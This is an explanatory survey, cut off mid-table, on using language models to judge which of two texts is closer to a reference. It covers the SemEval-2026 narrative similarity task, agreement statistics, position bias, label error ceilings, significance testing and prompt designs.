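# Language models as judges of which of two texts is closer to a reference: accuracy, model size, and open versus proprietary judges

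## The task and how success is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Such a model can compare texts as well as write them, and when researchers prompt it to compare or score texts they call it a judge. One job for a judge involves three texts: a reference text and two candidates. The judge has to answer which candidate is more similar to the reference text. That answer is a similarity choice, and the three texts together are a triplet. (Some papers call the reference text the anchor.)

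Researchers use language models' judgments of which of two texts is closer to a reference to label data that people would otherwise label by hand, and to measure how similar the outputs of different systems are. How far they can trust the results depends on how often the judge is right, which is hard to measure. Most published work on model judges is about which of two answers is better, and a model that judges quality well may not be good at judging similarity.

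### A purse, a backpack and a ring

*Narrative Similarity* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the guidelines for people labelling data for SemEval-2026, uses the example of a lost purse to explain the task. SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which organisers release a dataset and teams submit systems designed to match the human labels.

In the reference text Anna loses her purse, which has important documents in it, and cannot find it. Dan finds it and gives it back. Candidate A is about Brian, who loses a backpack with only a water bottle inside and finds it after an hour. In candidate B Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, dives for it for hours and never finds it. The answer is A, because the lost thing turns up again. (Hatzel and colleagues add that a third party finds the backpack, as in the reference text. Actually Brian finds it himself, so the match is looser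 than their explanation suggests.)

In the changed version of the stories, the answer is B. The documents are in Brian's backpack instead of Anna's purse, and candidate B has a new ending in which a woman called Karen finds the ring while magnet fishing and returns it.

Suppose a program ignores the plot and counts shared words. In the first version, the purse story shares five different words with the ring story (loses, and, it, cannot, find) and two with the backpack story (in, it). In the second version, the counts are five and one. The program therefore picks the ring story both times, even though the new ending changed the correct answer. It is wrong on the first version and right on the second.

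Whether a judge's choice is correct depends on how similarity is defined. Hatzel and colleagues ask annotators to consider the abstract theme, the course of action and the outcome, and to weigh these by intuition. They tell annotators to ignore writing style, concrete setting, names, length and level of detail. In the reference story of one practice triplet, Alice and Bob marry and buy a farm. A story in which Harry and Louise build up a business counts as closer to it than one in which two neighbours called Alice and Bob quarrel over a tree.

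Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, distinguish similarity from relatedness, which is broader. For example, "surgeon" and "scalpel" are related but not similar. A researcher who asks a judge only which text is "more similar" leaves it unclear which of the two they mean.

### Four tasks that look alike

| Task | What the judge sees | Question | Accuracy from guessing |
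|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity choice | A reference text and two candidates | Which candidate is closer to the reference text? | 50% |
| Similarity score | Two texts | How similar are they, say from 1 to 7? | No single figure |
| Odd-one-out choice | Three texts, none of them a reference text | Which is least like the other two? | 33% |
| Quality choice | Two texts, often answers to one question | Which is better? | 50% |

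The odd-one-out choice is the easiest to mistake for a similarity choice, partly because cognitive scientists often call it "the triplet task". *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) used it with photographs of objects. Picking the odd one out of three is equivalent to picking the closest pair, so whether two objects are paired can depend on the third. In the paper's example, a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine.

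An odd-one-out answer does not always show which of two texts is closer to a reference. If someone picks the purse story as the odd one out, we learn that the backpack and ring stories resemble each other most, but not which of them is closer to the purse story. The two tasks may also prompt different thinking. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for modelling odd-one-out choices, suggests, without testing it, that a reference object leads people to focus on its most prominent feature and compare the candidates on that alone.

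A judge's scores can also disagree with its choices. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), some people made similarity choices among 30 words for tools, reptiles and amphibians, and others rated every pair from 1 to 7. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of distances between the words, and the two maps shared 72% of their variation. For the language models, including GPT-3, the maps depended much more on the task. Those models are now old, and the study used single words rather than texts, but the result is still a reason not to treat how well a judge scores texts as evidence of how well it chooses between them.

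Choosing the better text is a different task from choosing the one closer to a reference. If the ring story were beautifully written and the backpack story dull, a quality judge would pick the ring story, but the difference in writing should not affect a similarity choice. The two tasks are easiest to confuse when researchers give a quality judge an example of a good answer as a guide, because the prompt then contains three texts, as a triplet does, even though the question is still which answer is better.

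### Why researchers prefer choices to scores

People use rating scales unevenly. One person may give a 7 where another gives an 8, some people stay near the middle, and a scale can be too coarse for one rater and too fine for another. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), people rated English words and short phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. When the same person rated the same term twice, minutes to days apart, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

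They also had people pick the most positive and the most negative of four terms. To compare the methods, they split each method's answers in half, ranked the terms from each half, and measured how well the two rankings correlated. With equal numbers of annotations, the correlation was 0.98 for the choices and 0.95 for the ratings. The gap was much larger on awkward items, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for the choices and 0.17 for the ratings.

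This evidence comes from judging sentiment by picking from four terms, so it supports similarity choices only by analogy. Abdalla and colleagues used the same best-and-worst method on pairs of sentences and got a split-half correlation of 0.84, but they did not test a rating scale for comparison. They do describe a problem with the rating scales in several older datasets, which asked raters to separate sentences that are merely on the same topic from sentences that share some details, a distinction that is often unclear.

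Choices are also simple to evaluate because each one either matches the label or doesn't. Researchers can therefore report accuracy, whereas scores would need a correlation. But a choice gives less information than a score. A score estimates how close two texts are, and researchers can use scores to rank many texts without comparing every pair. A choice leaves out the similarity gap, meaning how much closer one candidate is to the reference than the other. A triplet with a near-copy and an unrelated text therefore counts as much as one whose candidates are almost equally close to the reference.

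### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the judge's choice matches the label. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance. Scores are also less precise when there are fewer triplets. If a judge scores 75% on 400 triplets, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points.

The label usually comes from people, who disagree. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) uses triplets of single words, each with at least 17 human judgments, and takes the majority vote as the label, dropping ties. The average person matched the majority 82% of the time, so a judge that scores 82% on these triplets does about as well as a typical person. When some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge scores below 100%, and the highest accuracy it could reach is called the label ceiling.

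Percent agreement is the same arithmetic with neither side treated as correct: the share of triplets on which two raters make the same choice. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck, especially when both favour one answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two raters who gave each answer at their usual rates but ignored the texts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

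Suppose two judges each answer "first" on 95 of 100 triplets, and both answer "first" on 90 of them. They agree on 90% of the triplets, but judges who answer "first" that often would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each judge had answered "first" half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

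Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, raters' scores for the form of a summary were identical 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11.

For similarity choices, if researchers shuffle the candidates so that the correct one comes first in half the triplets, the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5 however often the judge answers "first". Kappa is then twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy means a kappa of 0.50, and reporting both adds no information.

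When judges choose the better of two texts, their raw agreement can be much higher than their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which people have compared models' answers, but a kappa of only about 0.48. The gap seems to come from lopsided labels, although the paper attributes it to balanced ones. With two balanced labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and a kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of about 0.71. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar gap for people on MT-Bench, whose agreement with one another is 0.827 before correction for chance and 0.478 after.

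That last figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is interpreted much like kappa but works for any number of raters, even when some skip items. For the labels behind the purse example, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* that the first two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 triplets, or 67%. Annotators picked the first story about 58% of the time, so they would agree 51% of the time by chance. Correcting for that gives roughly 0.33, which matches the alpha they report.

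They also asked annotators to tick which aspects of the story had mattered. Annotators ticked "abstract theme" in 98.6% of cases, which implies that two of them agreed on that box about 97% of the time, yet alpha was 0.05. When nearly everyone ticks a box, neither raw agreement nor alpha is much evidence of whether people see the same thing. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which studies safety labels rather than similarity or quality choices, uses raw agreement, kappa and alpha together.

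### Baselines that need no judge

A judge's accuracy means more next to that of a cheap method on the same triplets. The simplest is word overlap. One common version, the Dice coefficient, doubles the number of different words that two texts share and divides by the sum of their separate word counts:

$$\text{Dice}(X, Y) = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

In the first purse triplet, the reference text has 25 different words and the ring story has 20, with five in common, which gives a Dice coefficient of 10/45, or 0.22. The backpack story scores 4/50, or 0.08. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined, and it always ranks candidates in the same order as Dice.

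Word overlap is a cruder measure of similarity than a reader's judgment, but it is still useful. Across 5,500 sentence pairs, Abdalla and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.57 between Dice, a word-overlap score, and human ratings of relatedness. If choosing the text with more word overlap gives the right answer for most triplets in a test, a judge's high accuracy on that test is poor evidence that it follows the plot.

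The other usual baseline is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model places texts with related meanings near each other, so "physician" can match "doctor" with no shared letters to speak of. To make a choice, a program computes the cosine of the angle between the reference text's list and each candidate's, and takes the candidate with the higher value:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

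Unlike a judge, an embedding model never sees the three texts together. The SemEval organisers' *Task Details* page describes one track in which systems choose between the candidates and another in which they must embed each story without reference to any other. An embedding model therefore has to fix in advance which features of a story count, while a judge can look at what separates the two candidates. On the SemEval test triplets, which the organisers selected to be hard, word overlap scored 56.25% and a small embedding model 58.5%.

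Closeness between embeddings can also differ from closeness as people judge it. Linhardt and colleagues tested embeddings from inside language models with "cat" as the reference word and "rat" and "meow" as the candidates. Most people chose "meow", but in every model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the embedding of "cat" was closer to that of "rat".

### Model size and access to models

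The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* have between 270 million and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A single parameter count is misleading for many large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the smaller number of parameters used for each token, largely determines how much computation that token takes. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters in total and about 37 billion active for any one token. It is larger than a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token if you compare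 total counts, but smaller if you compare active counts.

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, while a proprietary model is available only through its maker's service. Many people also use open-weight models through a paid service, so the distinction depends on whether the parameters can be downloaded. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", since makers of open-weight models often keep their training data private.

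Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, rerun it years later and examine its internals, as Linhardt and colleagues did to get their embeddings. The maker of a proprietary judge can change or withdraw it and usually doesn't publish its parameter count, so most evidence on how accuracy varies with size comes from open-weight models.

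## What the theory of paired comparison predicts about judge errors

Judges of any size get some triplets wrong. The theory of paired comparison, which psychologists developed to explain such errors in people, also applies to triplets. It predicts that wrong and reversed choices will cluster in triplets whose two candidates are almost equally close to the reference text. Similar reasoning gives an estimate of how many human labels are wrong and how much those errors distort a judge's measured accuracy.

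### From handwriting to triplets

People who compare the same two handwriting samples several times do not always prefer the same one. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by supposing that a person's impression of each sample fluctuates. The person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so the preference changes more often when the samples are closer in quality.

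Thurstone defined his scale so that one person's impressions of a sample follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version of his model, the impressions of all samples vary equally and independently, and the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the average impressions, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the impressions around their averages, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because each comparison involves two fluctuating impressions.

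In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with simpler arithmetic. Each item has a positive worth $\pi$, and A wins with probability $\pi_A / (\pi_A + \pi_B)$, so an item with three times the worth of its rival wins three-quarters of the time. This probability equals the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, applied to $\log \pi_A - \log \pi_B$. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with the same idea in 1929, for chess players. He also says that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models give very similar results in practice, citing a comparison on typewriter carbon paper.

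Both models describe which of two things has more of some attribute, so they apply directly to choices about quality. For a similarity choice, the attribute is closeness to the reference text. In *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) write the triplet version as a logistic function of the difference between two squared distances. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) lists the logistic and normal curves as the two most common choices for triplets.

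Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the similarity of each candidate to the reference text, so that the similarity gap is $\Delta = s_A - s_B$. Let $\gamma$ be the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices respond to that gap. Then

$$P(\text{judge chooses } A) = \sigma(\gamma\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\Delta}}$$

The product $\gamma\Delta$ is the scaled gap. At a scaled gap of 0.2 the judge picks the closer candidate about 55% of the time, and at a scaled gap of 2 about 88% of the time. (A normal curve with the same slope at zero gives 55% and 89.5%, so little depends on which model one uses.)

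A judge with twice the sensitivity would score 60% on the harder triplets and 98% on the easier ones. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the first judge would score 72% and the more sensitive one 79%. But the first judge would score 88% on a test that had only the easier triplets. Accuracy figures from two tests therefore don't show which judge is better unless the tests are about equally hard.

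From choices alone, researchers can estimate only the gap multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, because doubling every gap and halving the sensitivity leaves all the predictions unchanged. They can fix the units by setting a typical person's sensitivity to 1 and estimating each gap from people's choices. If 15 of 17 people choose the same candidate, the odds are 15 to 2, so the triplet's estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 7.5, or about 2.

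Researchers have fit models of this family to language models' choices. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 similarity choices on word triplets from each of 77 open-weight models. From each model's choices, they built a map in which words lie closer together the more often the model chose them as similar.

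The theory treats errors as noise around the true gap, but some errors are systematic. The word-counting program, for example, picks the ring story every time. Frequent errors on triplets with a large gap therefore suggest that a judge is measuring something other than the intended kind of similarity. Bradley reports a similar pattern in food and consumer testing. His model usually fitted well, but when it didn't, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

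Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's choices only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". If half of the SemEval-2026 annotators care mostly about the outcome and half about the theme, their pooled choices could split close to 50/50 even on a triplet that each of them finds easy.

### Why some choices reverse after a swap

Position bias needs one more term. Let $g$ be the scaled gap in favour of A, and let $b$ be the judge's preference for whichever candidate comes first (negative if it prefers the second). Then

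$$P(A \mid A \text{ first}) = \sigma(g + b), \qquad P(A \mid A \text{ second}) = \sigma(g - b)$$

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both use a term like this for quality choices. A researcher can estimate $b$ separately from the gap by showing the same pair in both orders, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains.

Now take a deterministic judge, one that always gives its most probable answer. It chooses A whenever the expression inside $\sigma$ is positive. Suppose A is the closer candidate and the judge favours the first position, so $g$ and $b$ are both positive:

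- With A first, $g + b$ is positive, so the judge chooses A.
- With A second, the judge chooses A if $g$ is larger than $b$, and B if $g$ is smaller than $b$.

The judge therefore reverses its choice exactly when the scaled gap is smaller than $b$. If B is closer or the judge favours the second position, the same rule holds for the absolute values, $|g| < |b|$. (For a deterministic judge, $g$ is the gap implied by the judge's own probabilities, which may differ from the gap people see.)

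So position bias shows up on close triplets. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found the same pattern in quality choices. A deterministic judge with $b = 1$ would reverse every choice at a scaled gap of 0.2 when the two texts are swapped, and none at a gap of 2. The same judge would therefore have an order consistency of 0% on triplets with the smaller gap and 100% on triplets with the larger one. On each reversed triplet it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those triplets is 50%.

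Many judges sample their answers from their probabilities, so they sometimes reverse a choice even without position bias. The table gives the model's predictions for such a judge when it sees each triplet once in each order.

| Scaled gap | Position term $b$ | Accuracy, closer candidate first | Accuracy, closer candidate second | Average accuracy | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
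| 0.2 | 1 | 77% | 31% | 54% | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 21% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 29% |

On the closest triplets, a strong position bias ($b = 1$) raises the chance of a reversal only from 50% to 60%. The direction of the reversals reveals the bias much more clearly. Without position bias, the judge picks the candidate shown first both times in 25% of cases and the one shown second both times in another 25%. With the bias, these figures are 53% and 7%.

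The table also shows that position bias lowers average accuracy even when both orders are used equally. At a scaled gap of 2, average accuracy is 84% with position bias and 88% without. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small gaps, averaging over the two orders makes a judge seem about $1 - D^2$ times as sensitive as it is. $D$ is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the rate at which it picks the second. If it picks the first 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8, and the judge seems only 36% as sensitive as it is.

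The formula was tested on quality choices by 15 judges, with some prompts used to estimate position bias and others to measure sensitivity. The predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the statistical model included position. The algebra is the same for similarity choices, so a judge with a poor score may be able to tell the candidates apart fairly well but lose accuracy because of the order in which they appear.

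Such a correction can recover little when a judge's choices contain almost no information about the texts. Another judge in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when it was given the same answers in both orders. Its adjusted sensitivity was zero, so the researchers had to leave it out of the check.

### How many labels are right

Annotators make errors too. Nobody can look up which of the SemEval-2026 labels are wrong, but the rate at which annotators agree gives an estimate. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

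$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

The first two annotators agreed on 67% of triplets, which gives a $p$ of about 79%. Hatzel and colleagues also accounted for the annotators' tendency to pick the first story and got 78%.

A label that two annotators agree on is more reliable than either annotator alone, since both would have to make the same mistake for it to be wrong. Its chance of being right is

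$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1 - p)^2}$$

With $p$ at 78% this is about 93%, and allowing for the tendency to pick the first story brings it to just under 92%. When the first two annotators disagree, their votes cancel out and a third annotator decides, so the label is right only 78% of the time. The released data has 831 labels of the first kind and 208 of the second:

$$\frac{831 \times 0.92 + 208 \times 0.78}{1039} \approx 0.89$$

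The label ceiling is therefore about 89%. *TamilEOT* (2026) similarly calculates a ceiling of 97.1% for a dataset of telephone speech, and notes that accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors.

Hatzel and colleagues call 89% an upper bound because their calculation assumes that every triplet is equally hard. The theory of paired comparison implies that triplets vary in difficulty, so the true ceiling could be much lower. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half the triplets and 61% of the time on the other half. They would still agree on 67% of triplets, but the label ceiling would be about 84%, even before accounting for position bias.

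Annotators may also share errors, for instance if the same detail misleads both of them. Their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived an upper limit on accuracy that still holds in this case, provided that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. For equally accurate annotators, the limit is the square root of the agreement rate, which here is 82%.

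These predictions assume that each triplet has a right answer. There may not be one when the two texts are almost equally close to the reference, and Hatzel and colleagues accept that a true label does not fully capture the ambiguity of their task.

### What a score of 78% could mean

The winning system in the SemEval-2026 competition matched 78% of the test labels. Since some of those labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be higher or lower. Let $x$ be a judge's true accuracy, $L$ the share of labels that are right, and $m$ the share of labels the judge matches. With only two possible answers, the judge matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of the label errors,

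$$m = xL + (1 - x)(1 - L), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{m - (1 - L)}{2L - 1}$$

With $m = 0.78$ and $L = 0.89$, this gives $x = 0.67/0.78$, or about 86%. (This figure is calculated here from the SemEval numbers. Hatzel and colleagues do not report it.)

They describe the winning system as roughly on par with individual annotators, but if errors are independent, it is better than a typical annotator. The system agrees with 78% of the labels, which are imperfect, while individual annotators are right an estimated 78% of the time. With independent errors, a new annotator of that accuracy would match only about 72% of the labels.

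Independence is a strong assumption, though. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which covers model judges in general, states that this kind of correction requires the judge's verdict to be unrelated to the human label once the true answer is fixed. The theory of paired comparison gives a reason to doubt that this holds, because close triplets are hard for both people and judges. The same surface detail, such as a shared setting, may also mislead both. In either case, the judge sometimes matches the human label because both are wrong.

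How much this matters depends on how often the judge is wrong on the 11% of triplets that are mislabeled. The next table holds the measured score fixed at 78%.

| How often the judge is wrong where the label is wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 89% |
| 14% of the time (independent errors) | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 78% |
| 78% of the time | 72% |
| Always | 67% |

The middle row illustrates a theorem of Xu and colleagues that accuracy against human labels understates true accuracy as long as the model is right more often than wrong where the labels are wrong. The 72% row follows from the assumption that a model is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one. This assumption comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns whether answers are correct rather than which text is closer. It might suit a judge trained on labels with the same faults, but it seems too pessimistic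 for one that has never seen such labels.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which a test that detects 80% of true cases appears to detect 96%, because its errors correlate with the older test's. Correcting for label errors may still be worthwhile. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that errors were independent biased the estimates, but was much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. For the SemEval winner, 86% is a reasonable estimate if shared errors are rare, but probably too high if they are common.

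Wrong labels can also make some triplets look harder than they are. The systems in the competition averaged 68% accuracy on triplets where the first two annotators agreed and 60% on those that needed a third vote. If the systems were in fact equally accurate on both groups, and their errors were independent of the label errors, the less reliable labels in the second group would alone lower the score from 68% to 62%, which is most of the drop.

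### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with perfect labels, a judge's score depends on which triplets happen to be in the test. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent triplets, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1 - a)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy on 400 triplets, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points. Halving the margin would take 1,600 triplets. The margin is somewhat too narrow if triplets share texts, as some do in the SemEval data, because a judge that misreads a story may get every triplet containing it wrong.

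Correcting for label errors widens the margin of error. The formula for $x$ divides by $2L - 1$, which is 0.78 here, so a margin of 4 points on the measured 78% becomes about 5 points on the corrected 86%. The wider margin doesn't include any uncertainty about the labels.

When two judges answer the same triplets, comparing their separate margins of error wastes information. The first and third systems in the competition scored 78% and 75%, or 312 and 300 correct out of 400. If they had answered different sets of triplets, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be about 6 points, and the difference could easily be luck. Because they answered the same set, only the triplets that exactly one of them got right help determine which is better.

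McNemar's test uses just those triplets. If the first judge alone is right on $n_1$ triplets and the second alone on $n_2$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_1 - n_2)^2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If two judges are equally accurate, each triplet that only one of them gets right is equally likely to favour either judge. When there are few such triplets, researchers can calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution instead of approximating it.

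Suppose the first system was right on 16 triplets that the third got wrong, and the third was right on 4 that the first got wrong. Equally accurate systems would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the counts were 56 and 44, the scores would still be 78% and 75%, but such systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Telling whether the difference is real therefore requires each system's result on every triplet, not just the two scores. The SemEval organisers have published these results for all teams.

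## Experiments on how the question is put to the judge

In the error models above, a judge's sensitivity and position bias are fixed, but both can change with the prompt. Researchers ask the question in at least six ways, which also differ in what happens when the judge finds the two candidates equally close.

### Six ways to ask

The simplest prompt shows the judge the purse story and its two candidates and ends with "Which story is more similar to the reference story? Answer A or B." A judge that rates the candidates equally close still has to pick a letter, so chance or position bias determines its answer. Researchers can offer "tie" as a third answer, but must then decide how to count ties.

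Another prompt is "Explain which story is closer to the reference story, then answer A or B." Asking for reasons first is called chain-of-thought prompting. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so the reasons can affect the answer only if they come first. When the two stories seem equally close, the judge still has to pick one, and it may give persuasive reasons for an arbitrary choice.

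A prompt can also ask the judge to compare the candidates on separate aspects of similarity: "Which story has the closer theme? Which has the closer course of action? Which has the closer outcome?" In the first version of the purse triplet, a judge might reasonably choose A on outcome and B on theme, since a ring and a purse full of documents both matter to their owners. Its answer on course of action would then decide the majority. Using an odd number of aspects and requiring a choice on each prevents ties.

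Separate scoring uses one prompt per candidate: "How similar is this story to the reference story, from 1 to 7?" The candidate with the higher score is judged closer to the reference. The judge never sees the candidates together, so it can't favour the one shown first, but it also can't compare them directly. Ties are common because the scale has only seven values, and the rule for ties affects the reported accuracy. A judge that gives equal scores on 20% of triplets and is right on 80% of the rest has an accuracy of 80% if the researcher drops the ties, 74% if each tie earns half a point, and 64% if ties count as errors.

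In the odd-one-out version, the prompt is "Which of these three stories is least like the other two?" If the judge names the backpack story, it has chosen the ring story as closer to the reference, the purse story. If it names the purse story, it has neither chosen between the other two nor declared a tie, so researchers have to drop the triplet or ask again. A judge that guesses will name the purse story a third of the time.

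Finally, researchers can read the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. If "A" has a probability of 0.62 and "B" has 0.31, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model chooses A at odds of 2 to 1. Exact ties almost never happen, and the odds show how close the choice was. In the notation of the previous section, when A comes first, the natural logarithm of the odds (here 0.69) is the scaled gap plus the position term, $g + b$.

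Some proprietary services don't reveal these probabilities, but researchers can estimate them by asking the same question several times and counting the votes. In *CascadeMind at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Kawada and Holyoak (2026) collected eight votes per triplet and used a separate set of narrative measures to settle the 5% of cases that ended in a tie.

### A complete prompt: LMAR

In *LMAR*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) published the full text of a triplet prompt that combines several of these ideas. They use the judge's similarity choices to train an embedding model, which then retrieves passages that answer questions in specialised fields such as medicine. To build a triplet, their program picks a reference paragraph at random, finds the paragraphs with the closest embeddings, and draws two of them as candidates, so both candidates tend to resemble the reference, at least by the embedding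 model's measure.

The prompt has the judge work in this order:

1. Read the reference text and the two candidates, each of which has a numbered label.
2. Compare the overall topics, and only then the context, entities or events.
3. Write down the reason for the choice.
4. Give the label of the closer candidate, in a fixed format that a program can read.

If the two candidates are equally similar to the reference text, the judge should reply only "Error", and the program discards the triplet.

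Zhao and colleagues describe this tie rule differently in their main text, where the judge should reply "Error" when both candidates are *highly* similar to the reference text. Under that rule, two near-copies of the reference text count as a tie even if one is slightly nearer, whereas the prompt's rule counts two unrelated candidates as a tie but not those near-copies. The main text's rule, which the published prompt leaves out, suits the purpose better because training pushes the losing candidate's embedding away from that of the reference text, which does harm if the two texts are alike.

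Their own example is a borderline case. The reference text introduces a study that compares ultrasound with X-ray for diagnosing fractures in children. One candidate concludes that ultrasound is an adequate alternative to X-ray, and the other lists how many fractures each method found. The embedding model initially gave the list a similarity to the reference text of 0.84 and the conclusion 0.78. The judge chose the conclusion, and after training the similarities were 0.66 for the list and 0.91 for the conclusion.

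Zhao and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that the conclusion answers the question the reference text raises. That standard is sensible for a system that looks for answers, but it is closer to relatedness than to similarity. Both candidates also seem to describe the same study as the reference text, so perhaps the judge should have replied "Error" under the rule in the main text.

The prompt's only sample answer picks the first candidate, which might encourage position bias. Zhao and colleagues don't test for this. They also don't measure the benefit of asking for reasons first, but cite earlier work for it. Their results measure how well the retrained embedding model finds passages, not how often the judge was right.

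### Written reasoning and worked examples

Several SemEval-2026 teams tested written reasoning on similarity choices. Hatzel and colleagues summarise the teams' findings without giving figures. TeleAI found that written reasoning worked much better than a standard prompt. COGNAC, the winning team, found it about as accurate as scoring aspects of the stories, but it took much more computation. FactUEP found that extended reasoning made its results worse. Team CV got slightly better results from worked examples (sample triplets with their answers, included in the prompt) than from written reasoning.

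These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams made different comparisons. TeleAI compared reasoning with a plain prompt. FactUEP's system already broke each comparison into aspects, so extended reasoning may have had little left to add. COGNAC's reasoning prompt also had the judge compare the stories by aspect, namely theme, course of action and outcome (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4*), so COGNAC was comparing two ways of using the same three aspects. The narrow lead in Team CV's results, on a few hundred triplets, could easily be luck.

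The teams' final scores don't isolate the effect of the prompt, since their systems also differ in model, examples and voting. Three entries that Hatzel and colleagues list as using chain-of-thought prompting scored 55.5%, 69.25% and 74%. A team called Yam repeatedly revised its prompt in response to failures and reached 73%. GPT-4o-mini scored 67% with the organisers' simple prompt, but the difference between this score and Yam's could come from the models as well as the prompts.

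The way the organisers selected triplets makes simple prompts look worse than they usually are. They asked two commercial models about each triplet and kept only the triplets on which the models disagreed. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one model matched the label on each remaining triplet, so their average accuracy was 50% by construction. In a pilot without this filter, models generally did very well with no worked examples. Elaborate prompts may therefore improve accuracy less on ordinary triplets, where a simple prompt leaves fewer errors to correct.

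In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small open-weight Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers to a request. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers ran the same prompt with this mode on and off, and showed every pair in both orders. With the mode off, they also tried adding worked examples, a rubric (a short list of criteria), or a reference answer written by the stronger model Claude Sonnet 3.5.

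The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged here with equal weight given to RewardBench's four categories. The last column compares the number of arithmetic operations with the number for the plain prompt.

| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1× |
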